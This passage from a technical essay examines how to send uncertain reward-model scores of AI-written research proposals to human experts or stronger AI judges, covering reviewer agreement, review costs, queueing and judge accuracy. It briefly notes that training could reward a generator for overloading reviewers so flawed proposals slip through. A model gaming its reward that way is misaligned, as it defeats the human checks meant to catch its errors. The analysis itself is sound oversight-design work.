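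Asking more reviewers would not settle most disagreements like these. When reviewers disagree about what results a technique will produce, an experiment could show who is right. When they disagree about how to weigh novelty against tractability, the developer has to decide what the generator should aim for.

Research on grant panels also suggests that discussion can reduce disagreement within a panel without making the final score more reliable. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework Programme for Research*, a study of a European grant scheme, cites earlier work that found this, though reviewers in the scheme itself agreed closely even before they met. The earlier findings match the bottom row of the TASTE results, where discussion did not improve agreement with outsiders.

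Discussion can also lower ratings. In *Problems with Evidence Assessment in COVID-19 Health Policy Impact Evaluation (PEACHPIE)*, three reviewers separately rated published studies of pandemic policies and then agreed on a joint rating. In 21 of 27 cases, the joint rating equalled the lowest of the three. The paper interprets this as a sign that discussion helps reviewers find flaws, which is plausible for finished studies with methods to check. With an unfamiliar proposal, the same tendency could let a single skeptic decide the outcome.

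### Agreement in conferences and grant review

Agreement among reviewers is also low outside AI safety and AI-written proposals. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent a sample of its submissions to two separate committees. According to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023), the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (25.9%) in 2014 and on 23.0% of the papers in 2021.

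These figures overstate how consistent the committees were, because the committees rejected most papers and could agree on many rejections by chance. At the 2021 acceptance rate of 22.7%, random decisions would have produced disagreement on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35% of papers. The 2021 figures also imply that when one committee accepted a paper, the other accepted it only about half the time. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) gives a similar figure for 2014. Agreement was even lower on which papers deserved special presentation. In 2021, one committee chose 29 and the other chose 25, with only three in common.

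Grant reviewers show a similar pattern. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the weaker applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Part of the gap arises because two reviewers can give a poor application very different scores that both fall below the funding line. Still, the results suggest that experts agree more readily on which proposals are inadequate than on which are outstanding. In the earlier example, a verdict against the flawed proposal C would then be more reliable than one in favor of the unfamiliar proposal B.

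Reviewers' scores are also a poor guide to later results when the applications are all fairly good. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a reanalysis of grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Among applications that scored in the top 20%, scores outside the top 2% barely predicted how productive the research would be. Experts can therefore be useful for spotting serious flaws but of little help in choosing between two sound proposals.

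One response is to add reviewers. The gain depends on the intraclass correlation r, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications, not from the reviewers or from chance. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over k reviewers:

Reliability = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) cites values of r between 0.17 and 0.37 from earlier studies of grant review. At r = 0.29, the value for one Norwegian funder, two reviewers give a reliability of 0.45, four give 0.62 and eight give 0.77. Reaching the common standard of 0.75 takes 6 reviewers per application at r = 0.37 and 15 at r = 0.17. If reviewers' errors are independent, as the formula assumes, averaging even two scores should help. The TASTE result does not refute this, because it included only 44 comparisons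 of averaged scores, too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

Replacing the most erratic reviewers would do little to reduce disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues analyzed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and measured how far each score was from the average for the same application. Only 3.1% of the variation in these distances came from some reviewers regularly scoring further from the average than others, while 24.1% came from some applications dividing reviewers more than others. Most of the rest had no identifiable source. The researchers expect clearer criteria and more structured reviews to bring small improvements at best.

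### Editors against a trained model

Experts who agree with each other can still be wrong. Gong and colleagues could measure accuracy because they asked which of four journal tiers had published the article behind each management pitch, and the answer was on record. Their 48 journal editors and editorial board members rated eight pitches each, which gave about three ratings per pitch.

Individual experts chose the right tier 36.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Their votes tied on 31 of the 120 pitches, and the majority was right on 41.6% of the other 89. The best fine-tuned model scored 59.2% on the full set. The majority vote of 174 junior researchers was right 40.8% of the time, but with about 21 ratings per pitch. With panels the same size as the experts', the junior researchers would have averaged 36.1%.

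Gong and colleagues' experts also could not tell when they were right. On a five-point scale, their confidence averaged 3.58 for correct ratings and 3.46 for incorrect ones, a difference that chance could explain. Familiarity with the topic did not predict accuracy either. These experts never discussed their ratings, and in TASTE, strong confidence was clearly informative only after discussion. Confidence may become more informative once someone has challenged the judgment, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to establish this.

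The comparison shows that a trained model can predict where an idea was published better than experts who spend about two minutes on it. It doesn't show that the model is better at recognizing good research, because the tier of journal a paper reaches also depends on how well the authors carried out the study and wrote it up, which reviewers they got and what the editor decided. The pitches left out the methods and results, so an expert who correctly recognized a good idea was counted as wrong if poor execution had sent the paper to a minor journal. The model had also learned from 4,479 management pitches with known tiers, while the experts had only a set of criteria and spent a median of about 15 minutes on all eight pitches.

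The experts roughly agreed on which pitches were better, but they drew the lines between tiers in different places. Their agreement on exact tiers was only 0.047, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.307 when near misses received credit. This is a reason to ask reviewers which of two proposals is better instead of asking them to grade each one.

### Experts on the cases where the model is unsure

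Escalation sends experts only the cases where the model is unsure, so overall accuracy is not quite the right comparison. Gong and colleagues' supplementary results allow a rough estimate of accuracy on those cases. Their three smaller models were right 67–70% of the time on the half of the management pitches where they were more confident, which, given their overall accuracy, means they were right 47–50% of the time on the other half.

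The model scored 70% on the half of the pitches it was more confident about and 58% overall, so it scored about 46% on the other half, which is still higher than the experts' 41.6%. If the experts judged that other half instead, and were equally accurate on all kinds of pitch, overall accuracy would fall from 58% to 56%.

But the experts could be unusually good at the pitches that the model gets wrong. Gong and colleagues checked this on the 89 pitches with a majority verdict, using a combination of two fine-tuned models:

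| | Expert majority right | Expert majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Models right | 24 | 32 |
| Models wrong | 13 | 20 |

The experts were about as accurate on the pitches that the models got wrong (13 of 33, or 39%) as on those that the models got right (24 of 56, or 43%). The experts, the models, or both were right on 69 of the 89 pitches (77.5%), compared with 62.9% for the models alone. Gong and colleagues present the 77.5% as an upper bound, because reaching it would require knowing in every case whether to trust the experts or the models.

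The bound also overstates how much the experts helped. Someone picking tiers at random would be right on about eight of the 33 pitches that the models missed, which alone would raise the bound to 72%. The experts were right on only about five more.

The same table shows how good the selection of cases would have to be. Let e be the share of escalated pitches that the models got wrong. Replacing the models' answers with the experts' corrects 39% of those errors but spoils 57% of the answers that were right (32 of 56). Accuracy improves only if

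0.39 e > 0.57 (1 − e), which means e > 59%

On the less confident half of the pitches, the models were wrong 50–53% of the time, not quite often enough for expert review to improve accuracy. This is a rough estimate from only 89 pitches, but it shows that sending uncertain cases to experts can lower accuracy even when the model's confidence is informative.

Experts may do better on a generator's proposals. When a kind of proposal is missing from the training data, the model loses the advantage it had on Gong and colleagues' pitches, while an expert can still reason about whether the method would work. A developer can test this by checking whether the reward model or the reviewers better predicted the results of proposed studies that have since been completed.

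### A review protocol

The evidence for matching proposals to narrow specialists is mixed. The TASTE researchers sometimes judged work outside their own area. They disagreed most often because they had different empirical expectations, so Baig and colleagues recommend organizing future reviews around narrower expertise. But in the Norwegian data, reviewers chosen for their subject knowledge disagreed slightly more than general panel members, and in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, expertise made no difference to agreement about funding.

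It still makes sense to match each proposal with a specialist in its topic, because a specialist is more likely to know that someone has already done the study or that the method fails. This should reduce factual mistakes, though not necessarily disagreement. Reviewers should also be free to decline proposals they do not feel able to judge, as they were in TASTE.

Reviewers should not see the reward model's score. A reviewer who sees that C scored 0.80 may look less hard for its flaw, and the verdict would then partly repeat the score it was meant to check. Escalation also reveals that the reward model was uncertain about a proposal, so the developer should mix escalated proposals with the random sample of confidently scored ones. Reviewers should also finish their own assessments before seeing anyone else's.

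Each reviewer then compares the unfamiliar proposal with one whose quality is already well established. This supplies the comparison that the reward model lacked, and it doesn't depend on reviewers drawing the lines between grades in the same places. An overall score for each proposal is also worth collecting, because the size of the gap between the two scores helps identify the more reliable verdicts. The TASTE instructions encouraged researchers to call a tie when they had no real preference, and told them to ignore faults that are easy to fix later, such as the choice of dataset.

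Before any discussion, reviewers write down their confidence and their reasons. Written reasons help a partner spot a misreading and help the developer see whether a disagreement is about facts, expectations or priorities. Reviewers should rate their confidence again after the discussion, because in TASTE it was the post-discussion rating that identified the more reliable judgments.

Two people are enough for the discussion, and it makes sense to start with what the proposal says and what earlier studies have found. Each reviewer then revises their own verdict, because requiring a joint one would risk the drift towards the lowest rating that occurred with the pandemic studies. At the TASTE researchers' pace, reading and discussing a proposal takes each reviewer about ten minutes.

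The developer should keep the first scores, the revised scores and any remaining dissent. If one reviewer rates proposal B at 0.9 and the other at 0.1, the average of 0.5 makes it look mediocre, although neither reviewer thinks so. Hesselberg and colleagues point out that disagreement can reflect real differences of perspective, and that reviewers who always agree may be too alike to notice what the others miss. A split over whether a method will work may justify a small pilot experiment.

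The developer also needs to know how reliable the verdicts are. The better test, as in TASTE, is to give some of the same pairs to reviewers who took no part in the discussion, because agreement between two people who have just talked is a poor guide.

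## Deciding how many proposals the experts can review

A generator can write a thousand more proposals overnight, but the experts' time for reviewing them does not increase. The developer therefore has to decide which proposals the experts should review and what happens to the rest.

### What a verdict costs

The timings in TASTE give a rough estimate of the expert time needed. Each researcher spent 90 minutes scoring 15 proposals and 60 minutes discussing them, or ten minutes per proposal. Four researchers judged each proposal, so review took 40 minutes of expert time per proposal and about 90 hours for all 135.

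Baig and colleagues got 92 test pairs out of those 90 hours, or about one per hour. But the pairs overlap, because they draw on only 50 proposals. Before the team limited how often a proposal could appear, it had 166 pairs at about half an hour each, and a single proposal appeared in 40 of them. Making more pairs from the same readings reduces the time per pair but adds little information.

Other developers will probably need more reviewer time per proposal. The TASTE proposals had fewer than 300 words, while the human-written ones they were based on had about 700. If reading time is proportional to length and discussion time stays the same, a 700-word proposal takes four reviewers 72 minutes. Recruiting and briefing the reviewers takes additional time.

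### When a review is worth its price

A review improves a decision only if it can change it. Take proposal B from the earlier example, with a score of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.30, and suppose the developer knows that A's quality is exactly 0.65. Without a review, the developer picks A. A perfect reviewer would reveal B's true quality, and the developer would switch to B whenever it turned out to be better. If B's quality follows a normal distribution, the average gain is

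Gain = s × [f(z) − z × P(z)], where z = gap between the scores / s

Here s is the standard deviation of the developer's estimate after the review, as seen beforehand. For a perfect reviewer, it equals B's own standard deviation. f(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and P(z) is the chance of a value above z. The gap is 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15, so z = 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5, f(z) = 0.352 and P(z) = 0.309:

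Gain = 0.30 × (0.352 − 0.5 × 0.309) = 0.059

Put differently, the developer switches to B 31% of the time and gains 0.19 on average when that happens.

Real reviewers make mistakes. Suppose a reviewer's rating equals B's true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.6. The developer should then combine the rating with the reward model's score, giving the rating a weight of

0.30² / (0.30² + 0.60²) = 0.09 / 0.45 = 0.2

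A rating one point above 0.50 raises the estimate for B by only 0.2, so B overtakes A only if the reviewer rates it above 1.25. The standard deviation s falls to 0.30 × √0.2 = 0.134. That gives z = 1.12, f(z) = 0.214 and P(z) = 0.132:

Gain = 0.134 × (0.214 − 1.12 × 0.132) = 0.009

The error removes about 85% of the review's value, and an error of this size is realistic. If true quality varies among proposals as much as it might for B, a weight of 0.2 means a single review has a reliability of 0.2, which is within the range Hesselberg and colleagues cite for grant review.

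Averaging independent ratings reduces the error:

| Reviewers | Error of the average | Gain | Gain per hour of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.009 | 0.053 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.019 | 0.056 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.030 | 0.045 |

The second reviewer adds slightly more than the first, because one noisy rating rarely overturns the choice of A. The third and fourth add less. Two reviewers make the best use of the time for proposals like B, though the best number depends on the gap and the error.

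To compare a review's benefit with the time it takes, the developer has to express both in the same unit. The human-written proposals behind TASTE were for four-month projects with one or two researchers and a computing budget of $15,000 a month. Four months of one person's work is about 640 hours. If a one-point improvement in quality is worth that much, a single review with an error of 0.6 takes ten minutes and provides a benefit worth nearly six hours of work. Even a poor second opinion is therefore worth getting before a laboratory commits to a project.

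Most proposals that a generator writes during training never become projects. If only one comparison in a hundred decides what a laboratory does, the same review gains about three and a half minutes on average, which is less time than it takes. This calculation leaves out the benefit of using the verdict to train the reward model.

Proposal C scores 0.80 and also has a standard deviation of 0.30. The formula gives a perfect review of C the same value, 0.059. Because C is 0.15 ahead of A instead of 0.15 behind, the gain comes from dropping C when it turns out to be worse than A. The real gain is probably larger, because optimization selects for proposals that the reward model overrates. If proposals like C have a true average quality of 0.65, a perfect review gains 0.12.

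### Uncertainty that cannot change the choice

Suppose proposal D would try a new method on a minor question. Nobody knows whether the method works, so D's quality could be anywhere between 0 and 0.60. If every value is equally likely, its standard deviation is 0.17. Even the best possible verdict would leave D below A, so reviewing D cannot improve this choice. Proposal E has a score of 0.64 and a standard deviation of only 0.05, but a perfect review would gain 0.015. A rule that escalates the most uncertain proposals first would send D to the reviewers before E.

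The rule from Zhao and Jun also skips comparisons with a clear winner, but it keeps selecting near ties for review, where a mistake does little harm. The gain formula stops selecting them much sooner. It also gives a quick way to screen proposals. The part in brackets never exceeds 0.4 when the gap is measured as a positive number, so no review can gain more than 0.4 times the proposal's standard deviation, which for E is 0.02.

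Chow's reject rule is a simpler version of this calculation. The engineer C. K. Chow developed it for machines that read printed characters and could leave a doubtful character to a person. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right one costs nothing and handing the case over costs c. If the machine's best answer is right with probability p, acting on it has an expected cost of 1 − p. The machine should therefore hand the case over when

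1 − p > c

Under Chow's rule, if the penalty for escalating is 0.2, the machine should answer only when it is at least 80% confident. The reward model gives A a 69% chance of being better than B, so a developer would escalate this pair at any penalty below 0.31.

Two of the rule's assumptions fit research proposals badly. It treats all mistakes as equally costly, although choosing a slightly worse proposal does less harm than choosing a useless one. And it assumes that the person always gets the answer right. If the reviewer errs with probability e and the developer simply adopts the verdict, the condition becomes

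1 − p > c + e

The TASTE researchers' solo judgments were about 62% accurate, so e = 0.38 in the previous section's simple model. Even a free review would help only when the reward model is less than 62% confident. With reviewers who are 80% accurate and a price of 0.05, that limit rises to 75%, so better reviewers justify more escalation even with the same reward model.

### Sixty proposals a week

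Ten experts who each give four hours a week supply 40 hours, enough to review 60 proposals at 40 minutes each. If the generator produces 2,000 proposals a week, the system can escalate 3% of them. Using two reviewers per proposal lowers that to 1.5%.

Reviewing the random sample of confidently scored proposals uses the same expert hours. If four people read each proposal, the 60 random reviews in the earlier example would use up the whole week.

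Once the experts' hours are fixed, their hourly pay no longer affects which proposals to review. Reading one proposal means leaving another unread, so the developer gives up what a review of the other would have gained. The developer should rank proposals by expected gain per minute of review and work down the list until the time runs out.

It is tempting to keep the experts fully busy, but proposals then wait much longer. A simple queue shows why. Treat the panel as a single reviewer who can finish 60 proposals a week on average, and suppose that proposals arrive at random moments and that review times vary randomly. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time from arrival to verdict, in weeks, is

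Time = 1 / (60 − arrivals per week)

| Arrivals per week | Share of capacity in use | Average time to a verdict | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 0.2 working days | 1 |
| 54 | 90% | 0.8 working days | 9 |
| 57 | 95% | 1.7 working days | 19 |
| 59 | 98% | 5 working days | 59 |

Increasing arrivals from 57 to 59 proposals triples the wait. The backlog from a busy day carries over, but reviewers cannot save spare hours from a quiet day for later. Near full capacity, there are too few quiet days to clear the backlog, and at 60 or more arrivals the average wait grows without limit.

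Real waits will be even longer, because several reviewers have to find time to meet and a generator often delivers hundreds of proposals at once. Training continues in the meantime, so a verdict that arrives three weeks late may concern a kind of proposal that the generator has stopped writing.

### Thresholds and budgets

A developer could escalate every proposal whose standard deviation exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.25, but this can overload the experts when the reward model most needs their reviews. Suppose that 3% of the 2,000 weekly proposals exceed the threshold at first, which exactly fills the 60 places. Training then moves the generator into a field that was rare in the reward model's training data, and 15% exceed the threshold. The experts now receive 300 proposals a week for 60 places, so after four weeks the backlog is 960 proposals, or 16 weeks of work.

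With a fixed budget, the developer instead escalates the 60 proposals with the highest expected gain. If more proposals are uncertain, the workload stays the same and the gain needed to get a place rises. The uncertainty estimates also don't need to be as accurate as they do with a threshold. If they all double, far more proposals pass the threshold, but the 60 selected under a budget change only where the ranking changes.

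A budget keeps the queue from growing and directs the available reviews to where they help most, but it doesn't add reviews, so 240 of the 300 uncertain proposals still go unread. In a quiet week, reviewers may read proposals that aren't worth the time a review takes. The developer can prevent this by setting a minimum expected gain for review and using any leftover hours on the random sample.

The journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) took the budget approach when it opened in 2022. It had more than 150 editors and 1,500 reviewers, but limited how many papers each could handle, so it could take 150 submissions a month. The editors would not accept longer waits or heavier workloads, so they planned to pause submissions whenever the journal was full. In June 2026, with submissions growing rapidly, TMLR also announced annual limits per author.

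### The shortage of reviewers

The specialists a developer would ask to judge AI-written proposals already review for conferences and journals, where their workload is growing fast. STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. Its 2027 committee expected 1,200 to 1,600, and possibly far more without new rules, because AI tools have made papers much easier to produce. The committee limited each author to five submissions so that its 99 members could still discuss the papers properly. STOC's public list nevertheless contains 1,665 papers, about 17 for every committee member.

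Machine-learning conferences are much larger. The International Conference on Learning Representations received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 conference, for which 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews (ICLR, 2026). Submissions for the 2027 edition reached 60,000, according to the STOC committee. According to *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026), the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence drew nearly 29,000 papers, about twice as many as the year before, and its program committee tripled to 28,000 people.

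Recruiting at that pace is hard to sustain without lowering standards. ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) reports that submissions to this shared review service for conferences on language technology rose by 62% between January and May 2026, from 10,518 to 17,087. The number of reviewers rose by 23%, and the number of qualified area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviews, rose from 1,415 to 1,424. The organizers assigned more reviewing to authors with several submissions and lowered the qualifications for reviewers, acknowledging that review quality might suffer. They attributed the overload to too many papers written in good faith, so filtering out junk would not have solved it.

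Overloaded reviewers may also hand the work to an AI model without telling anyone. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) describes an experiment at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which involved over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers who had been told not to use language models said they had used one. The policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions at the conference. In escalation, though, a developer who pays for an independent human verdict could unknowingly get a verdict from a model with the same blind spots as the reward model.

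These figures are for finished papers, which take far longer to judge than a 300-word proposal. A developer can also pay reviewers, as the TASTE team did, whereas conferences mostly rely on volunteers. Paying specialists can get more of their time, but it can't quickly increase how many there are.

### Ways to save reviewers' time

For 2027, ICLR limits each author to 20 papers, and authors who have never published at a major conference in the field may submit only one paper without an experienced co-author. At the 2026 conference, about 20% of submissions had no author qualified to review. The organizers rejected a quarter of these without review and accepted the others at about half the rate of papers with authors on the program committee. Yet many were excellent, so limiting newcomers will also keep out some good work.

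In 2025, several conferences enforced their limits on papers per author by rejecting the excess in order of ID number. Li, Song and Zhang (2025) warn in *Accept More, Reject Less* that this can throw out valuable work. For example, if two authors are each one paper over the limit, rejecting one paper they wrote together brings both within it, but going by ID number may reject two. On eleven years of ICLR data, their method avoids up to 19% of the unnecessary rejections.

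A developer can limit the number of proposals more easily than a conference can, by having the generator write fewer. Cutting 2,000 proposals to 500 raises the share that experts can review from 3% to 12%. If quality is normally distributed, the best of 500 proposals is on average only about 0.4 standard deviations worse than the best of 2,000, which nobody could reliably have found. The cut should come before scoring, because keeping only the 500 highest-scoring proposals would discard proposals like B before any reviewer saw them.

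Removing near-duplicates first could greatly reduce the number of proposals the experts have to read, because generators trained on a reward tend to repeat whatever scored well. If the 300 uncertain proposals fall into 60 groups of near-copies, the panel can read one from each group. Conferences have had a similar problem. ICLR reported possible cases of authors submitting several slightly different versions of one paper, and *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues) announced measures against large numbers of papers that vary a single theme.

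Similar wording can hide an important difference, such as a control experiment that only one version includes. If the developer groups proposals by the reward model's features, the grouping will also miss differences that those features don't capture. Reviewers can check for missed differences by reading a second proposal from a few of the groups. If the verdicts within a group differ, the groups are too broad.

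One expert could spend two minutes on each of the 300 proposals and pass on only those that deserve a full review. This would take ten hours and leave time for 45 full reviews instead of 60, which is worthwhile if a quick reading reliably removes weak proposals. Gong and colleagues' experts, who spent about as long on each pitch, did only moderately better than guessing, so a first reader should not try to rank proposals. It is safer to have the reader reject a proposal only for a specific fault, such as repeating an experiment that someone has already done, and not because it seems strange.

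STOC requires a 20 to 30 minute video of an author explaining the paper. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but STOC lets them reject a paper for a poor talk alone. This works partly because making the video takes time and shows whether the authors understand their results. A generator can produce an explanation as easily as the proposal, so a good explanation gives reviewers little information.

Even automated checks can create work. In 2026, ICLR used software to look for references to nonexistent publications. The software raised so many false alarms that people had to check the results by hand, and at least three people reviewed each paper with flagged references. A developer should count this follow-up work when estimating how much work a filter saves.

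The panel could save time by starting with two reviewers and adding two more only if they disagree. If half the proposals need only two, the average reviewer time per proposal falls from 40 to 30 minutes, and the panel can review 80 proposals a week instead of 60. Whether agreement is a good reason to stop depends on the reviewers' accuracy. When two independent reviewers who are each 62% accurate agree on which of two proposals is better, they are right 73% of the time. At 80% accuracy, they are right 94% of the time. With weak reviewers, the developer would stop early on many wrong verdicts, and would do better to add reviewers where the expected gain from another opinion is still high.

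Of these four measures, writing fewer proposals and removing duplicates look safest, because neither relies on a hasty judgment of an unfamiliar idea. They may still not be enough. If removing duplicates reduces the 300 uncertain proposals to 100 and each takes 30 minutes to review on average, the panel has 50 hours of work and only 40 hours to do it. A stronger AI model could do some of the reviews, if its verdicts are good enough.

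### Proposals that nobody has time to read

Some journals now reject papers because they have no one to review them. *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) describes one such rejection, which the computational biologist Stephen Turner received in late 2026. The journal told him that submissions had risen dramatically and that it did not have the capacity to consider his paper. For 2027, ICLR planned to reject papers above its limits at random. Researchers called the rejections unfair, according to *Anger at ‘arbitrary’ conference rejections after submissions soar* (Times Higher Education, 2026), while the organizers said they had to cut some papers after an influx of poorly written AI-generated work.

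Unlike a random cut, rejecting unread proposals in an escalation system puts unfamiliar work at a disadvantage, because only uncertain proposals need review. A always stays under consideration, while B is rejected whenever the panel is full, which could be 80% of the time if there are 60 places for 300 proposals. This treats uncertainty more harshly than the original penalty, which only lowered B's score. If the developer also records unread proposals as failures, the generator learns that unfamiliar ideas usually fail, whatever their quality.

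Letting unread proposals keep their scores creates the opposite problem, because C would win with its flaw undetected. Training could even reward the generator for overloading the panel, because reviewers can check a smaller share of the uncertain proposals when it writes more of them.

The better choice is to treat an unread proposal as undecided. It goes on a waiting list, and the developer neither carries it out nor counts it as a failure until a reviewer has read it. Its training score in the meantime is a separate question. If the developer has to choose a project today, A can go ahead while B and C wait.

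If the waiting list grows by 240 proposals a week, many proposals will soon be rejected in effect, because the experts will never reach them. The developer can slow the generator until the list stops growing, an option that conferences don't have. If the list still needs shortening, the developer should first remove proposals like D, for which no plausible verdict would change a decision.

It also makes sense to fill some places by lottery, because an original proposal that the reward model scores far too low would otherwise rank low every week. Suppose the developer fills 45 of the 60 places by expected gain and draws the other 15 at random from the remaining 255 uncertain proposals. Each of those 255 has about a 6% chance of a review that week, regardless of the reward model's score.

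The developer should also track how many uncertain proposals go unread. The escalation rate cannot show a shortage of reviewers, because it is 3% both in the week when 60 proposals need review and in the week when 300 do.

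## Using a stronger AI model as the reviewer

An AI judge, a large language model that compares two proposals, could take over the 20 proposals that the experts in the earlier example had no time to review. It costs far less than an expert and can work around the clock. But its verdict replaces the reward model's prediction, so it has to be right more often than the reward model on the pairs it receives:

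Gain in accuracy = share of pairs sent × (judge's accuracy on them − reward model's accuracy on them)

### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger model

Xu and colleagues measured this gain on pairs of chatbot answers. When their small reward model's SNGP uncertainty about a pair passed a threshold, the system sent the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. They lowered the threshold step by step and compared each setting with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

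| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

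On RewardBench, sending 42.5% of the pairs to the judge gained 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for sending all of them. On RM-Bench, sending 44.1% gained 13.9 points, compared with 20.1 for sending all of them. The 6.2-point difference on RM-Bench comes from pairs on which the reward model had low uncertainty but the judge would still have done better.

The gain also depended on the subject. On RM-Bench's mathematics questions, the reward model alone scored 59.5% and the judge alone scored 95.7%. Sending uncertain pairs to the judge raised accuracy to 83.5%. On safety questions the two scored almost the same, and accuracy rose only from 91.2% to 92.7%.

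The judge is slow. Scoring RewardBench took 107 seconds with the reward model alone, 609 seconds with 42.5% of pairs sent to the judge, and 1,113 seconds with all of them sent. On RM-Bench, the corresponding times were 518, 3,007 and 5,642 seconds. Uncertain pairs took longer to judge than random ones, probably because they were harder, but sending them still gave a higher score in about the same total time. On RewardBench, sending uncertain pairs reached 90.6% in 540 seconds, while sending random pairs reached 89.1% in 541 seconds.

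Xu and colleagues then used the combined system to train a chatbot. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, the chatbot's win rate was 28.1% after training with the reward model alone and 29.8% when the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs were sent to the judge. Sending a similar number of random pairs gave 28.5%. This evidence is weaker than the accuracy results, because two runs that sent fewer random pairs scored 26.5% and 27.7%, below the run without a judge. Adding a better judge should not lower the win rate, so differences of about a point may be chance.

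During this training, the system treated every verdict as nearly certain, replacing the reward model's predicted gap with a large fixed one (or with zero for a tie). If "nearly certain" means 99%, the fixed gap is ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.6, which suits a judge that is almost always right. For a judge that is right 60% of the time, the gap should be ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.4, so a gap of 4.6 would be more than ten times too large.

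The team chose DeepSeek-R1 because it had scored well on RewardBench and RM-Bench, but neither benchmark tests how well a model judges research proposals. Before using a stronger model as the reviewer, the developer of a proposal generator would need to find out whether it is also better at judging research.

### AI judges on research proposals

Baig and colleagues asked 19 language models to predict the researchers' preferences on the 92 TASTE pairs. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, compared with an estimated 77% for researchers. Kimi K3 followed with 59%, and the lowest score was 41%. With 92 pairs, random guessing scores between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from chance. Newer models did not consistently do better. Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, scored 56%, while Opus 5, from July 2026, scored 51%.

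Wrong labels cannot explain the whole gap. If errors are independent, the researchers' score implies that at least 77% of the labels are right. Even if only 77% are right, a model that matched 60% of the labels would pick the better proposal only about 69% of the time.

The models had two weaknesses. Showing the same two proposals in the opposite order changed the stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, and the models that changed most tended to score lowest. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had motivated it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of pairs written for different questions but only 31% of pairs written for the same question. Hiding the question raised accuracy on same-question pairs by an average of 17 points across five models. There were only 18 such pairs, but they matter most here because a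 generator usually writes several proposals for one question and the developer has to choose among them.

Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' answers about novelty tracked the researchers' preferences fairly well, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.51, but had little connection with the models' own overall preferences. Those overall preferences closely followed the models' answers about importance, which barely tracked the researchers' preferences. An AI judge may therefore recognize that proposal B is new and still give it no credit for that. Asking about novelty separately would at least make the judge's assessment of it available.

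A reader of Baig and colleagues' post about the benchmark objected that the models used few tokens and could not search the web. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared AI judges, including one that searched the literature, with 25,139 expert ratings. The judge with search did best, but no judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the experts' on any criterion. When the researchers turned the ratings into pairwise preferences, AI judges and reward models both performed near chance, so passing a pair from a reward model to an AI judge would have gained almost nothing.

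Other studies are more favorable to AI reviewers. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), which collected over 6,000 votes from 105 researchers, 14 AI judges matched the experts' overall preferences between 60% and 73% of the time, with most in the low to mid 60s. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports that an AI judge of likely citation impact agreed with human annotators in 46 of 60 comparisons between a generated idea and a reference idea.

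*IdeaScientist* (2026) found that the three best AI judges' scores for 50 proposals correlated with the average of two experts' scores at 0.51 to 0.59, about the same as the 0.56 correlation between the two experts. This comparison slightly favors the judges, because an average contains less noise than one expert's scores. A third expert whose scores correlated at 0.56 with those of each of the first two would have a correlation of about 0.63 with their average.

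The *IdeaScientist* proposals came from nine systems, which may have made the better ones easier to spot. The TASTE proposals all came from one model and one procedure. Proposals considered for escalation would also come from a single generator, so TASTE is probably the better guide to how an AI judge would perform on them.

### Judging whether the method is sound

An AI judge might do better on a narrower question. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell if a proposed experiment could test its hypothesis. They extracted 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR and removed the results. They treated the soundness scores from ICLR's reviewers, who had read the full papers, as the correct answers. For 327 proposals, they also got a verdict from a machine-learning researcher who saw only the proposal.

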